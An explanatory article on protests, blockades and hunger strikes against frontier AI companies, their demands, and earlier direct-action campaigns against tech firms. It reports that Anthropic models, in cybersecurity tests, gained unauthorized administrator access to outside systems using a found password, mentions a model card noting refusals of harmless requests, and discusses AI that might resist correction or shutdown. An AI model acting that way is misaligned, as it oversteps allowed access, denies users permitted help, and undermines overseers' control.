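# Protests, Blockades and Hunger Strikes Against AI Companies

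## Who protests against AI companies, and what they ask for

On November 19, 2026, Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, held the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. More than 100 people rallied outside its headquarters that day, and police arrested about four of them, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026).

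Protests against AI companies began in 2023. They target frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some protesters object to data centers, lost jobs or military contracts, but the movement's main organizers believe the companies are building something that could kill vast numbers of people.

Much of what these protesters do is direct action, which confronts the target through presence, obstruction or self-sacrifice instead of working only through elections, lobbying or courts. Some of it is also civil disobedience, which is deliberate, open and usually nonviolent lawbreaking that aims to change a law, policy or practice. Anthropic's IPO drew both. Most of the crowd only rallied, but *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) describes people in handcuffs who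 had blocked the front doors.

### Why they think the work is dangerous

Developers train a model on data and feedback rather than writing out its goals line by line, and they cannot yet reliably check what goals the training has produced. Researchers use the term "alignment" for the problem of getting a system to pursue what its makers intend. A misaligned chatbot is mostly a nuisance, but a misaligned system that plans better than people do and has access to computer networks might stop people from correcting it or switching it off. The fear is greatest about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task.

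Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing or training their successors. Progress may then speed itself up, which would leave less time to notice a mistake. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Code is a loose measure of research progress, so the figure is better evidence of a change in how the engineers work than of how much faster the models improve. Anthropic added that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, but that it could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for" and might raise the risk of humans losing control. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the company wanted AI developers, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began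 building their own successors.

Protesters often quote the companies. In an early article, reposted as *Well done Otto and Joep*, Joep Meindertsma, founder of the campaign group PauseAI, and Otto Barten, director of a nonprofit on existential risk, cited the warning by hundreds of industry and science leaders that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". By 2026, Anthropic was telling prospective investors in a securities filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). The same article reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger,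 a safety researcher at Anthropic, saw a more than 10% chance that AI could kill humans within a decade.

The filing also describes incidents in which four Anthropic models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access and then changed system settings. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

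A company about to sell shares has legal reasons to list every risk it can think of, and nobody can check a personal estimate of extinction against data. A remark by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is harder to dismiss because it concerns methods that exist now and goes against OpenAI's commercial interest. In a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". When AI company insiders petitioned Washington for a way to slow development, skeptics again accused established companies of seeking rules that would keep competitors out. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* calls this a charge, not a proven motive.

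### The groups

Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, in May 2023. Its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, the group coordinated protests in thirteen countries in May 2024. It now lists chapter leaders for a dozen countries besides the United Kingdom. PauseAI US is a separate organization directed by Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training.

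PauseAI takes its name from an open letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, asked for a six-month halt to AI training. Silicon Valley ignored the request, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that the institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. These campaigners use "pause" to mean a halt to the training or release of more capable models until stated safety conditions are met. PauseAI's conditions are democratic control over frontier AI and proof that it is safe. The group rejects lawbreaking.

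Stop AI grew out of a dispute within PauseAI over civil resistance. Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI and were both interested in civil resistance, which PauseAI did not allow, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. The two started Stop AI in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024, and a Stop AI press release (2025) lists Derek Allen as a third co-founder. Reichstadter had already climbed a Washington bridge in 2022 to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. In 2024, three Stop AI members chained themselves to the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and Reichstadter later fasted outside Anthropic.

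Reichstadter and Kirchner were no longer in Stop AI by the end of 2025. The group said publicly that it had removed them, but UnHerd reported that Reichstadter left in August amid internal disputes. By April 2026, five people shared the group's leadership. Reichstadter kept protesting and was among those police arrested at Anthropic's debut.

Stop AI wants a permanent ban, though its members have described what it should cover differently. In its written proposal, the group asks governments to outlaw "smarter-than-human AI", which it equates with artificial general intelligence (AGI). Matthew Hall, then its interim leader, instead spoke of a global ban on artificial superintelligence in an interview with Levy (2025) for *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. That is a lower threshold than superintelligence,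 so a ban on AGI in that sense would take effect sooner and cover more of the companies' products.

"Stop the AI Race" is more a series of marches than a membership group. Michaël Trazzi, who fasted outside Google DeepMind in 2025, organizes it. The first march, on March 21, 2026, went from Anthropic's office to OpenAI's and then to xAI's. Stop The AI Race (2026) promised in advance that the march would be nonviolent, and its event page lists 189 registrations. Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, linked the march to Anthropic's removal of a pause commitment from its safety policy. For a second march in July, Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups, and quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's forecast that about half would come from "random anti-data-center-type groups".

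Alexander's forecast fits the wider change in 2026, when organizations with other priorities joined the protests. *Climate group broadens its scope* (Bravender, 2025) reported that the Sunrise Movement, a youth-led climate organization that dates from the first Trump administration, widened its mission in October 2025 to oppose what it calls Trump's authoritarianism. By March 2026, Trazzi's coalition included QuitGPT, a campaign for people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. That August, more than 30 students answered a call from Sunrise to rally at OpenAI's Washington lobbying office, where they talked about jobs, drinking water and the industry's political spending, according to Common Dreams (2026). Police arrested several of them. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that a New York group, Stop Funding Billionaires, protested at the Nasdaq exchange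 on the day of Anthropic's debut because it feared that index funds would fill workers' retirement savings with AI stock.

Such allies add to the number of protesters and are ready to face arrest, which many people in AI safety are not. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between AI safety advocates' warnings of urgent danger and their openness to drastic measures.

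### What they ask for

The smallest demand is for an on-screen warning to users that AI might kill everyone. Elliot Callender, a 22-year-old who began a hunger strike outside Anthropic four days after its debut, made this one of eight conditions and said he would end his fast if the company met any of them, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). He also made far larger demands, calling on Anthropic to stop work on recursive self-improvement and to put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty, according to Davis's *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening Outside of Anthropic's San Francisco Headquarters* (2026).

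Asking for a safety report is also a modest demand. PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025 because it believed the company had broken a promise to publish safety information about its new models. A company can meet this demand on its own, and outsiders can easily tell whether it has.

The "Stop the AI Race" marchers ask the head of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause, on the condition that every other major company in the world "credibly" makes the same promise. The demand addresses the reason that executives usually give for not stopping. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses ground and may make nobody safer. An Axios headline calls this a prisoner's dilemma (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The novelist Robin Sloan joined the July march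 because of the demand's "elegance" and would have stayed away from a vaguer protest against AI (Sloan, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, 2026).

The promise is easy to make because it is conditional. An executive could sign it and change nothing until competitors in the United States and China had also signed and there was a way to check that all of them were complying. The organizers propose independent auditors for this. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes tying pauses to test results rather than to other companies' promises. A developer would pause certain work whenever its model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would learn of the failure and pause related work, and all of them would resume only once they had adequate precautions in place.

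No company can grant a treaty or a permanent ban. Anthropic could lobby for a treaty, as Callender asked, but only governments could conclude one, and Stop AI addresses its demand directly to governments. Another position lies between a pause and a permanent ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence and released a survey of Americans about holding off until scientists agree that superintelligence would be safe and controllable. PauseAI could accept lifting such a prohibition if the evidence were good enough, but Stop AI's written demand does not allow for that.

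### Four ways a protest could change a company

One way protests could work is by costing the company money. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, an organizer argued in 2024 that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centers. The same post then says more modestly that the barricade is a nuisance to OpenAI, and that stopping AI takes many communities acting together to restrict data, labor, uses and hardware. The more modest claim is more plausible. Mills puts Anthropic's computing commitments at about $750 billion, and the company doesn't train its models in its offices, so blocking an office entrance only loses employees some hours of work. Protest could cost more where it delays a data center or drives customers away, and a PitchBook analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* discussed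 opposition to data centers as a risk to the company.

Protesters also want employees to put pressure on the companies. Trazzi addressed his 2025 fast to DeepMind's staff as well as its managers, and a later march in San Francisco invited AI company workers to join. Some already agree with the protesters. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives", stood in the crowd on the day of the debut. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge under which signatories would stop advancing AI models for a set number of months if enough employees at every frontier company signed. This applies the idea of a conditional pause to workers instead of chief executives. The pledge's force depends on the companies needing those workers, but Anthropic told investors that its models already write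 a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research.

Protesters also hope to change public opinion, which can influence a company through its customers, its recruits or the voters who elect its regulators. Many Americans are already wary of AI. In the US poll published with the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, 73% backed robust regulation and 64% opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the unregulated development then under way. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, used that last figure to claim that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, which overstates the result. The poll's sponsor was also campaigning for a ban at the time. People who backed regulation or opposed superintelligence in the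 poll may not support protesters who block a company's doors.

Only regulation could bind every company at once or lead to a treaty or a ban. In September 2026, the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws told the companies, in a letter hosted by the New York State Assembly (2026), that coordinated efforts to pace development were "likely the only mechanisms" able to prevent a catastrophe. Meanwhile, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were asking government to step in. When the federal government did not respond, Trazzi organized a march to San Francisco's City Hall to ask the mayor and supervisors to declare an AI emergency and halt frontier development in the city. On the other side, Common Dreams reported a projection that Leading the Future, a pro-AI political committee, would spend $200 million on the 2026 midterm elections.

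## Direct action against technology companies before AI safety protests

Workers, students and neighbors smashed machines, occupied laboratories and blocked company buses long before anyone used such tactics to protest AI. Enough time has passed since most of these campaigns to tell what their targets conceded and whether the concessions lasted.

### The Luddites, 1811 to 1816

The Luddites were English textile workers who destroyed machinery in organized raids. The movement began in 1811 around Nottingham, where knitters had worked on mechanical frames for generations and wanted to keep using them. They objected to employers who used wide frames to make cheap stockings out of cut and sewn cloth, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, and lowered pay. Raiders often broke those employers' frames and spared others nearby. They also sent threatening letters to mill owners and officials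 under the name of Ned Ludd, a legendary weaver. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this kind of machine breaking "collective bargaining by riot". The word "Luddite" later came to mean anyone who dislikes new technology.

Farther north, workers objected more to the machines themselves. Yorkshire croppers, who trimmed the surface of woolen cloth by hand, attacked shearing frames that did the job with fewer people. In Lancashire, rioters burned a powered weaving mill at Westhoughton in 1812.

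Some Nottingham employers raised pay for a while, but the government sent soldiers and, from March 20, 1812, made destroying a stocking or lace frame punishable by death. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York. The knitters also sought regulation of their trade through Parliament, but the House of Lords rejected a bill that the House of Commons had passed in 1812. Manufacturers still had their machines when the raids died out by about 1816.

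### War research at MIT and Stanford, 1969 to 1973

During the Vietnam War, students protested against their own universities' laboratories. The Instrumentation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had developed the computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the moon, and it also designed guidance systems for the Navy's nuclear missiles. In November 1969, several hundred demonstrators picketed the laboratory to demand an end to its weapons work, and police cleared them from the entrance.

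MIT decided in 1970 to give up the laboratory, which became an independent nonprofit, the Draper Laboratory, in 1973. Draper later designed guidance for the Trident missile. It still works on national security, and had about 2,000 employees and $765 million in revenue in 2023.

At Stanford, students occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory, which did classified military research, for nine days in April 1969. They also wanted the university to take closer control of the Stanford Research Institute, a contract research organization founded by Stanford's trustees in 1946, and stop its war work. An underground newspaper, the *Peninsula Observer*, had been attacking the institute. Stanford restricted classified research on campus, but its trustees made the institute independent in 1970. This was close to the opposite of what the students had asked for, because the university gave up whatever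 power it had over the institute's choice of projects. The institute, now called SRI International, continued to take military contracts.

MIT and Stanford no longer ran the laboratories in question. Students who mainly objected to their university's part in the war could count that as a success, but the missile work that others wanted to stop continued.

### Polaroid and South Africa, 1970 to 1977

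In October 1970, Caroline Hunter, a chemist at Polaroid in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and her colleague Ken Williams found a sample identity card for a South African government department. Polaroid's instant cameras could produce identity photographs in minutes, and South Africa's white government used such photographs in the passbooks that controlled where Black people could live and work. Hunter and Williams founded the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement, which demanded that the company leave South Africa, condemn apartheid and give its South African profits to liberation movements there. The group also called for a boycott of Polaroid's products.

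Polaroid soon announced it would stop selling to the South African government. In January 1971 it began what it called an experiment, under which it would stay in the country while its local distributor improved pay and training for Black employees. Polaroid fired Hunter that year.

Polaroid workers had publicized the company's sales to the South African government and won a ban on them. The company kept this policy for most of the 1970s. In November 1977, a leaked invoice revealed that its distributor had secretly continued selling to the government despite the ban, and Polaroid stopped doing business with the distributor that month.

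### The San Francisco bus blockades, 2013 to 2014

On December 9, 2013, activists in San Francisco surrounded a private bus taking Google employees to work. Google, Apple, Facebook and other companies ran such shuttles from the city to their campuses farther south and used public bus stops without paying. The activists blamed the technology industry for rising rents and evictions, and the buses were the most visible sign of the industry. More blockades followed over the next months.

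In January 2014 the city's transport agency approved a trial under which the companies would pay about a dollar each time a bus used a public stop. Google gave $6.8 million in February to fund free public transport for young people. The city made the shuttle program permanent on February 1, 2016. The protesters got an answer to their complaint about bus stops in less than two months, mostly from the city. The fee did nothing about evictions, which were the larger grievance, and it gave the shuttles a legal footing they had not had before.

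### Google's Project Maven, 2018

The companies' own employees started the later campaigns, which concerned how customers used the products. In September 2017, Google signed a contract that let the US Defense Department use its AI tools to analyze drone footage for a program called Project Maven. The technology site Gizmodo revealed the work in March 2018. Google had tried to hide its role by working through another contractor, according to The Intercept (2018).

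Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company "should not be in the business of war", in a letter that Global News printed in full. They asked Google to cancel Maven and adopt a policy of never building warfare technology. SiliconANGLE (2018) reported that about 4,000 employees signed the letter, and Fortune (2018) reported that about a dozen resigned. Outside researchers supported them in an open letter, which the sociologist Antonio Casilli was among the first to sign (Casilli (2018), *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing*).

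Google replied that its tools were for "non-offensive uses only" and that the contract was worth just $9 million. SiliconANGLE reported that internal emails put the value at $15 million, and The Intercept found that Google expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Even $250 million a year would have been small for a company whose parent, Alphabet, took in about $111 billion in 2017. Google mainly stood to lose a way into bigger military contracts.

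On June 1, 2018, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the Maven contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). She said there would be "no follow-on" (The Washington Times, 2018). People at the meeting told Gizmodo that Greene also said Google would not choose to take on Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company, as relayed in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, also reported that Google hoped to head off a staff rebellion. Companies rarely explain a retreat so plainly, which makes Maven the clearest case here of employee pressure changing a decision.

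Google met only some of the employees' demands. It completed the contract instead of canceling it, and the AI principles it published on June 7, 2018 ruled out weapons but allowed other military work. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including the data analysis company Palantir. In February 2025, Google revised its principles and dropped the promise not to build AI weapons.

### The sit-ins at Google, April 2024

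Google's employees had less success against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. Workers at both companies condemned the contract in an anonymous letter in October 2021. The letter led to No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign to get the companies to cancel it. On April 16, 2024, employees sat in at Google offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of Greene's successor, Thomas Kurian. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and about 20 more within a week.

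Google kept the Nimbus contract. It was harder to give up than Maven, a small contract that Google only had to let expire, because Nimbus was worth far more and its terms appear to bar Google and Amazon from refusing service to particular parts of the Israeli government. Google's management had also become much more willing to fire employees. The digital rights group EFF later wrote to both companies to ask how they were keeping their human rights promises, and neither gave a substantive answer.

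### No Azure for Apartheid at Microsoft, 2024 to 2026

Current and former Microsoft workers launched a similar campaign in May 2024, its organizers told The New Arab. They named it No Azure for Apartheid, after Microsoft's cloud platform. Their main demand was for Microsoft to end all of its contracts with the Israeli military and government. They also wanted the company to disclose and audit its ties to Israel, call for a ceasefire in Gaza, and protect employees who spoke up for Palestinians, according to the campaign's *Microsoft: End Complicity in Apartheid and Genocide*.

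Microsoft fired two of the campaigners in October 2024, hours after they held a lunchtime vigil at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington. In February 2025 it ejected five employees from a meeting with the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and in April it fired two more who had protested at its 50th anniversary event, Fortune (2025) reported. On May 15 Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

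On August 6, 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They had interviewed 11 people at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian had obtained internal Microsoft documents, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. Intelligence sources told them the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes. Microsoft denied knowing that anyone was using its products to spy on civilians. On August 15 it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, because the new allegations were "additional and precise".

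The largest protests began on August 19 and 20, when activists camped on a plaza at Microsoft's Redmond headquarters. Freeman and Halverson, in *Protesters occupy Microsoft HQ over Israel ties again*, counted 18 arrests on the second day; later reports said 20. The following Sunday, protesters in kayaks held up banners in front of the lakeside homes of Nadella and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. On August 26, seven people occupied Smith's office until police removed and arrested them. Only two of the seven still worked for Microsoft, Smith told reporters that afternoon (GeekWire). FOX 13 Seattle reported that 25 people were arrested in eight days. Microsoft fired four employees by the end of the week.

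On September 25, Smith told staff that Microsoft had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry. The investigation had found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's report, including records of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands.

#### Who deserves the credit

Smith thanked the Guardian in his message to staff, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, and did not mention the protests. He had said in August that occupations were "not necessary" to get the company's attention. The campaigners disagree. Nisreen Jaradat, a former employee, noted in Progressive International's *How Microsoft Workers Helped Halt a Major Contract With the Israeli Military* (2025), an article sympathetic to the campaign, that Microsoft acted less than a month after the August protests. Each side has an interest in its own version, because a company does not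 want to encourage people to occupy its offices and a campaign needs victories to keep its supporters.

The order of events suggests that journalism, more than protest, led to Microsoft's second investigation. Microsoft opened it nine days after the Guardian's article and several days before the encampment, so the August protests cannot have caused it. More than a year of campaigning had produced only a review that cleared the company. The second investigation could reach a different result because the reporters had described a particular unit, a particular use and a data center, which Microsoft could check against its own business records. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that the company could not get without looking into a customer's data.

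Employees mattered too. The exposé depended partly on sources at Microsoft, and other employees had kept raising the subject inside the company. The campaign claimed more than 2,100 signatures there on its petition, and Microsoft gave employees' concerns as one reason for its first review. Another fired worker, Anna Hattle, recalled that Microsoft published the results of that review the same afternoon executives received a petition. The petition may have hurried the announcement, but the review must have begun well before then, since it involved interviews with dozens of employees.

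The effect of the occupations is the hardest to judge. They brought a crowd of reporters to Smith's office, where he repeated in public that the company was investigating. This probably made it more awkward for Microsoft to clear itself a second time, but no published document shows that the occupations affected the decision. *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, the Guardian's account as published in the Irish Examiner, credits the newspaper's own investigation and also notes pressure from employees and investors. The investors posed little financial threat. The 60 who had asked Microsoft in July to review how it monitors customers together held only $80 million of shares in a company worth more than $3 trillion.

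#### How much changed

Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's article, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. If it did, Microsoft's decision ended only its own part in the surveillance. The campaigners say the Israeli military still has more than 600 Microsoft subscriptions. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other rights groups welcomed Microsoft's decision and asked for a wider review of its business with the Israeli authorities.

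Microsoft closed the matter on June 4, 2026. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, it promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts and closer attention to employees with foreign security clearances. It had also set up a channel for staff to report concerns anonymously. It continues to sell other software, cloud and AI services to the ministry. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel's use* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that the head of Microsoft's Israeli business was leaving by then, after what local media described as a controversy over ethics violations. A year after the encampment, the organizers were still calling on Microsoft to cut its ties with the Israeli military (KIRO 7, *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*, 2026).

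### What the successful campaigns had that AI safety protests lack

Polaroid, Google and Microsoft each made a narrow concession. Campaigners had asked for far more, but each company could meet part of the demand by itself. Polaroid banned sales to one government, Google gave up one contract, and Microsoft withdrew some services from one military unit. All three campaigns also had insiders who could embarrass their employer, leak its documents or threaten to leave. And all three could point to something that was already happening, which at Polaroid and Microsoft was the control or surveillance of identifiable people. The Google employees who opposed Project Maven could point to a signed contract, but they feared where it would lead, which is closer to the position of AI safety protesters.

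These few well-known cases do not establish a rule. The Nimbus campaigners also had insiders, but Google fired them, while the bus protesters got a quick response without any insiders.

Apart from small requests such as a safety report or an on-screen warning, AI safety protesters want a pause by every company, a treaty or a ban, and no obvious partial concession would satisfy them. The 2026 protests over OpenAI's government contracts more closely resemble earlier protests against technology companies, because OpenAI can end a contract without waiting for its rivals.

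AI safety protesters have more support among industry insiders than most of the earlier campaigns did at the start. But few of the AI workers who resigned or petitioned the US government to act have joined a blockade or hunger strike, and the petitioners did not refuse to do their own work. The Google employees who opposed Project Maven made their demand to the company itself, and some quit in protest.

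The harm that AI safety protesters fear most has not happened, so no leaked invoice or storage record can prove it. Real incidents, such as the break-ins by Anthropic's models during tests, are evidence that the companies' controls fail. Concluding from them that AI could cause human extinction takes a further argument, which a company can reject even if it acknowledges the incidents.

The older cases also show that work dropped by one institution could continue elsewhere, which is a bigger problem for AI safety protesters than it was for earlier campaigners. The missile research went on outside MIT, other contractors took over Maven, and Unit 8200 reportedly looked for another cloud provider. An employee who did not want to take part in a war could accept such an outcome, but a protester who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone gains little if Anthropic stops and a competitor builds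 it instead. The "Stop the AI Race" marchers' conditional pause would avoid this problem, but no company can bring one about alone, whereas Google could let Maven lapse without anyone else's agreement.

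## Protests outside company offices, 2023 to mid-2025

The AI safety movement's first protests at company offices were small and lawful. PauseAI lists 15 protests between May 2023 and February 2024, including some outside parliaments and summits. It marks two of the 15 as not officially its own.

### Microsoft, Sam Altman and Google DeepMind, 2023

On May 23, 2023, five PauseAI members stood outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels to protest against an AI event the company was hosting (Volpicelli, 2023). One carried a placard calling a 10 percent risk of extinction unacceptable. In its announcement, PauseAI (2023) said it chose Microsoft because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was racing Google and Anthropic. But the group addressed its demands to governments, particularly the European Union, asking them to hold a summit on the risks of AI and to pause development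 until they were prepared. Microsoft could not meet either demand. The protest received some press attention. Britain hosted an AI safety summit that November, but the protest probably had little to do with it.

PauseAI calls the Brussels protest its first public action, but it lists two slightly earlier ones, at Google DeepMind in London from May 19 to 22 and at OpenAI in San Francisco on May 20. On May 24, protesters gathered at University College London, where Altman was speaking during a tour of Europe. PauseAI lists that protest as unofficial and gives no turnout. At least one London protest that year had only two participants, Alistair Stewart and Joseph Miller. They held it near King's Cross, where DeepMind has its offices, as Loubser recalled in the local newspaper article *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*. Miller later became director of PauseAI UK.

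### Meta and the release of model weights, September 2023

Holly Elmore led a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office on September 29, 2023. She wanted Meta to stop publishing the weights of its AI models, a step it could take without waiting for a government or a competitor to act.

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. OpenAI and Google kept the weights of their main models on their own servers and let customers use the models by sending requests. This allows a company to block a user, fix a flaw or withdraw the model. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, run the model on other computers and retrain it not to refuse dangerous requests. The company can't delete those copies or make people install a safer version.

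Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers in February 2023, and someone soon leaked the weights. Guzman (2023) reported that anyone could download the model, tamper with it and use it as they liked. Meta said it would continue its open research and later released Llama 2 publicly. The protesters called this "irreversible proliferation" in a notice that appears in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023).

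Elmore's main point, as DailyAI reported it, was that makers lose control of a model once they release it. IEEE Spectrum's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI* contrasted the protesters' view with that of open-release supporters, who argue that people can trust AI only if outsiders can inspect it. Inspection helps researchers find flaws, but it doesn't make a release reversible.

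The organizers weakened their case by calling Meta's existing models "fundamentally unsafe" in *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation*, because critics could easily answer that the models of 2023 were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. Their better argument, in the same text, was that Meta intended to release more advanced models in the same way and would be unable to take back a dangerous one. Meta did not change course. In May 2024 its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, promoted Llama 3 as the company's latest open source model in a statement included in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

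### OpenAI and the military, February 2024

In January 2024, OpenAI deleted a ban on military use from its usage policy. News reports then said the company was working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity. On February 12, dozens of people from PauseAI and No AGI protested at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, according to The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office*.

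The organizers wanted OpenAI to end its work with the Pentagon and refuse military clients. They argued that nobody could trust a company whose ethical boundaries "can be revised out of convenience" (JobsNHire, *OpenAI Deleted Ban on Military Use of GPT*, 2024). Elmore told VentureBeat that PauseAI had a much broader aim, a global and indefinite pause on developing AGI until it was safe, but that she would be "so happy" if OpenAI also ended its relationship with the military.

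OpenAI could have stopped working with the Pentagon without agreeing with the protesters about extinction, but it did not. In London the year after the protest, PauseAI developed the complaint about a company rewriting its own rules. Protesters returned in 2026 over OpenAI's government contracts.

### Why PauseAI stayed within the law

VentureBeat photographed Elmore next to Sam Kirchner, the founder of No AGI, in front of OpenAI's office. Both wanted AGI development to stop, at least until someone could show it was safe. But they soon disagreed about civil resistance and parted ways, and Kirchner co-founded Stop AI.

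Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within a few years may think a lawful rally is too weak a response and that breaking the law is justified, especially when the company can wait for the crowd to go home. Arrests also show the public that protesters are willing to be punished for their beliefs.

PauseAI had a code of conduct for protesters and relied on political support that arrests could have put at risk. It wanted legislators to regulate AI companies, and its volunteers in Britain wrote to their members of Parliament. Politicians might hesitate to sign a letter from a campaign whose organizers were awaiting trial. Obeying the law also suited PauseAI's accusation in 2025 that Google had broken its word.

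### The promise Google made at Seoul

On June 30, 2025, PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's offices in King's Cross over the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's most advanced AI model at the time. The promise it invoked dated from May 21, 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies, including Google, had agreed to a set of voluntary commitments. Three paragraphs of the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) mattered to the dispute:

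- Paragraph I commits companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it. They should also consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", for example from independent testers or their home governments.
- Paragraph VII commits them to be open about how they carry this out, unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society.
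- Paragraph VIII commits them to explain how, "if at all", governments, researchers and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks.

The companies also agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations. But they accepted no deadline for publishing a safety report on each new model and no penalty for failing to publish one, and they did not promise to let the British government test anything. The text defines a company's home government as the government of the country where it is headquartered, which for Google is the United States.

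At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports on all major releases more powerful than existing models, including the results of safety evaluations. This promise fitted part of PauseAI's complaint better than the later Seoul commitments did. PauseAI mentioned it but built its case on Seoul. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* argued that holding Google to account would protect the legitimacy of the international AI summits and make it easier to pass regulation.

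### What was missing when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out

Google released the model on March 25, 2025, as an "experimental" version and within days opened it to all its free users. It published no safety report. According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), a spokesperson told Fortune on April 2 that Google had tested the model internally before release and that a report was coming. The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether British or American government evaluators had tested it. On April 3, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was experimental.

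On April 16, Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), 22 days after it released the model. A model card describes a model and how its developer tested it. This one listed the main safety limitations as a tendency to refuse harmless requests and a sometimes "preachy" tone. It mentioned tests for dangerous capabilities but gave no results, and it named no outside tester. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". Google replied that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

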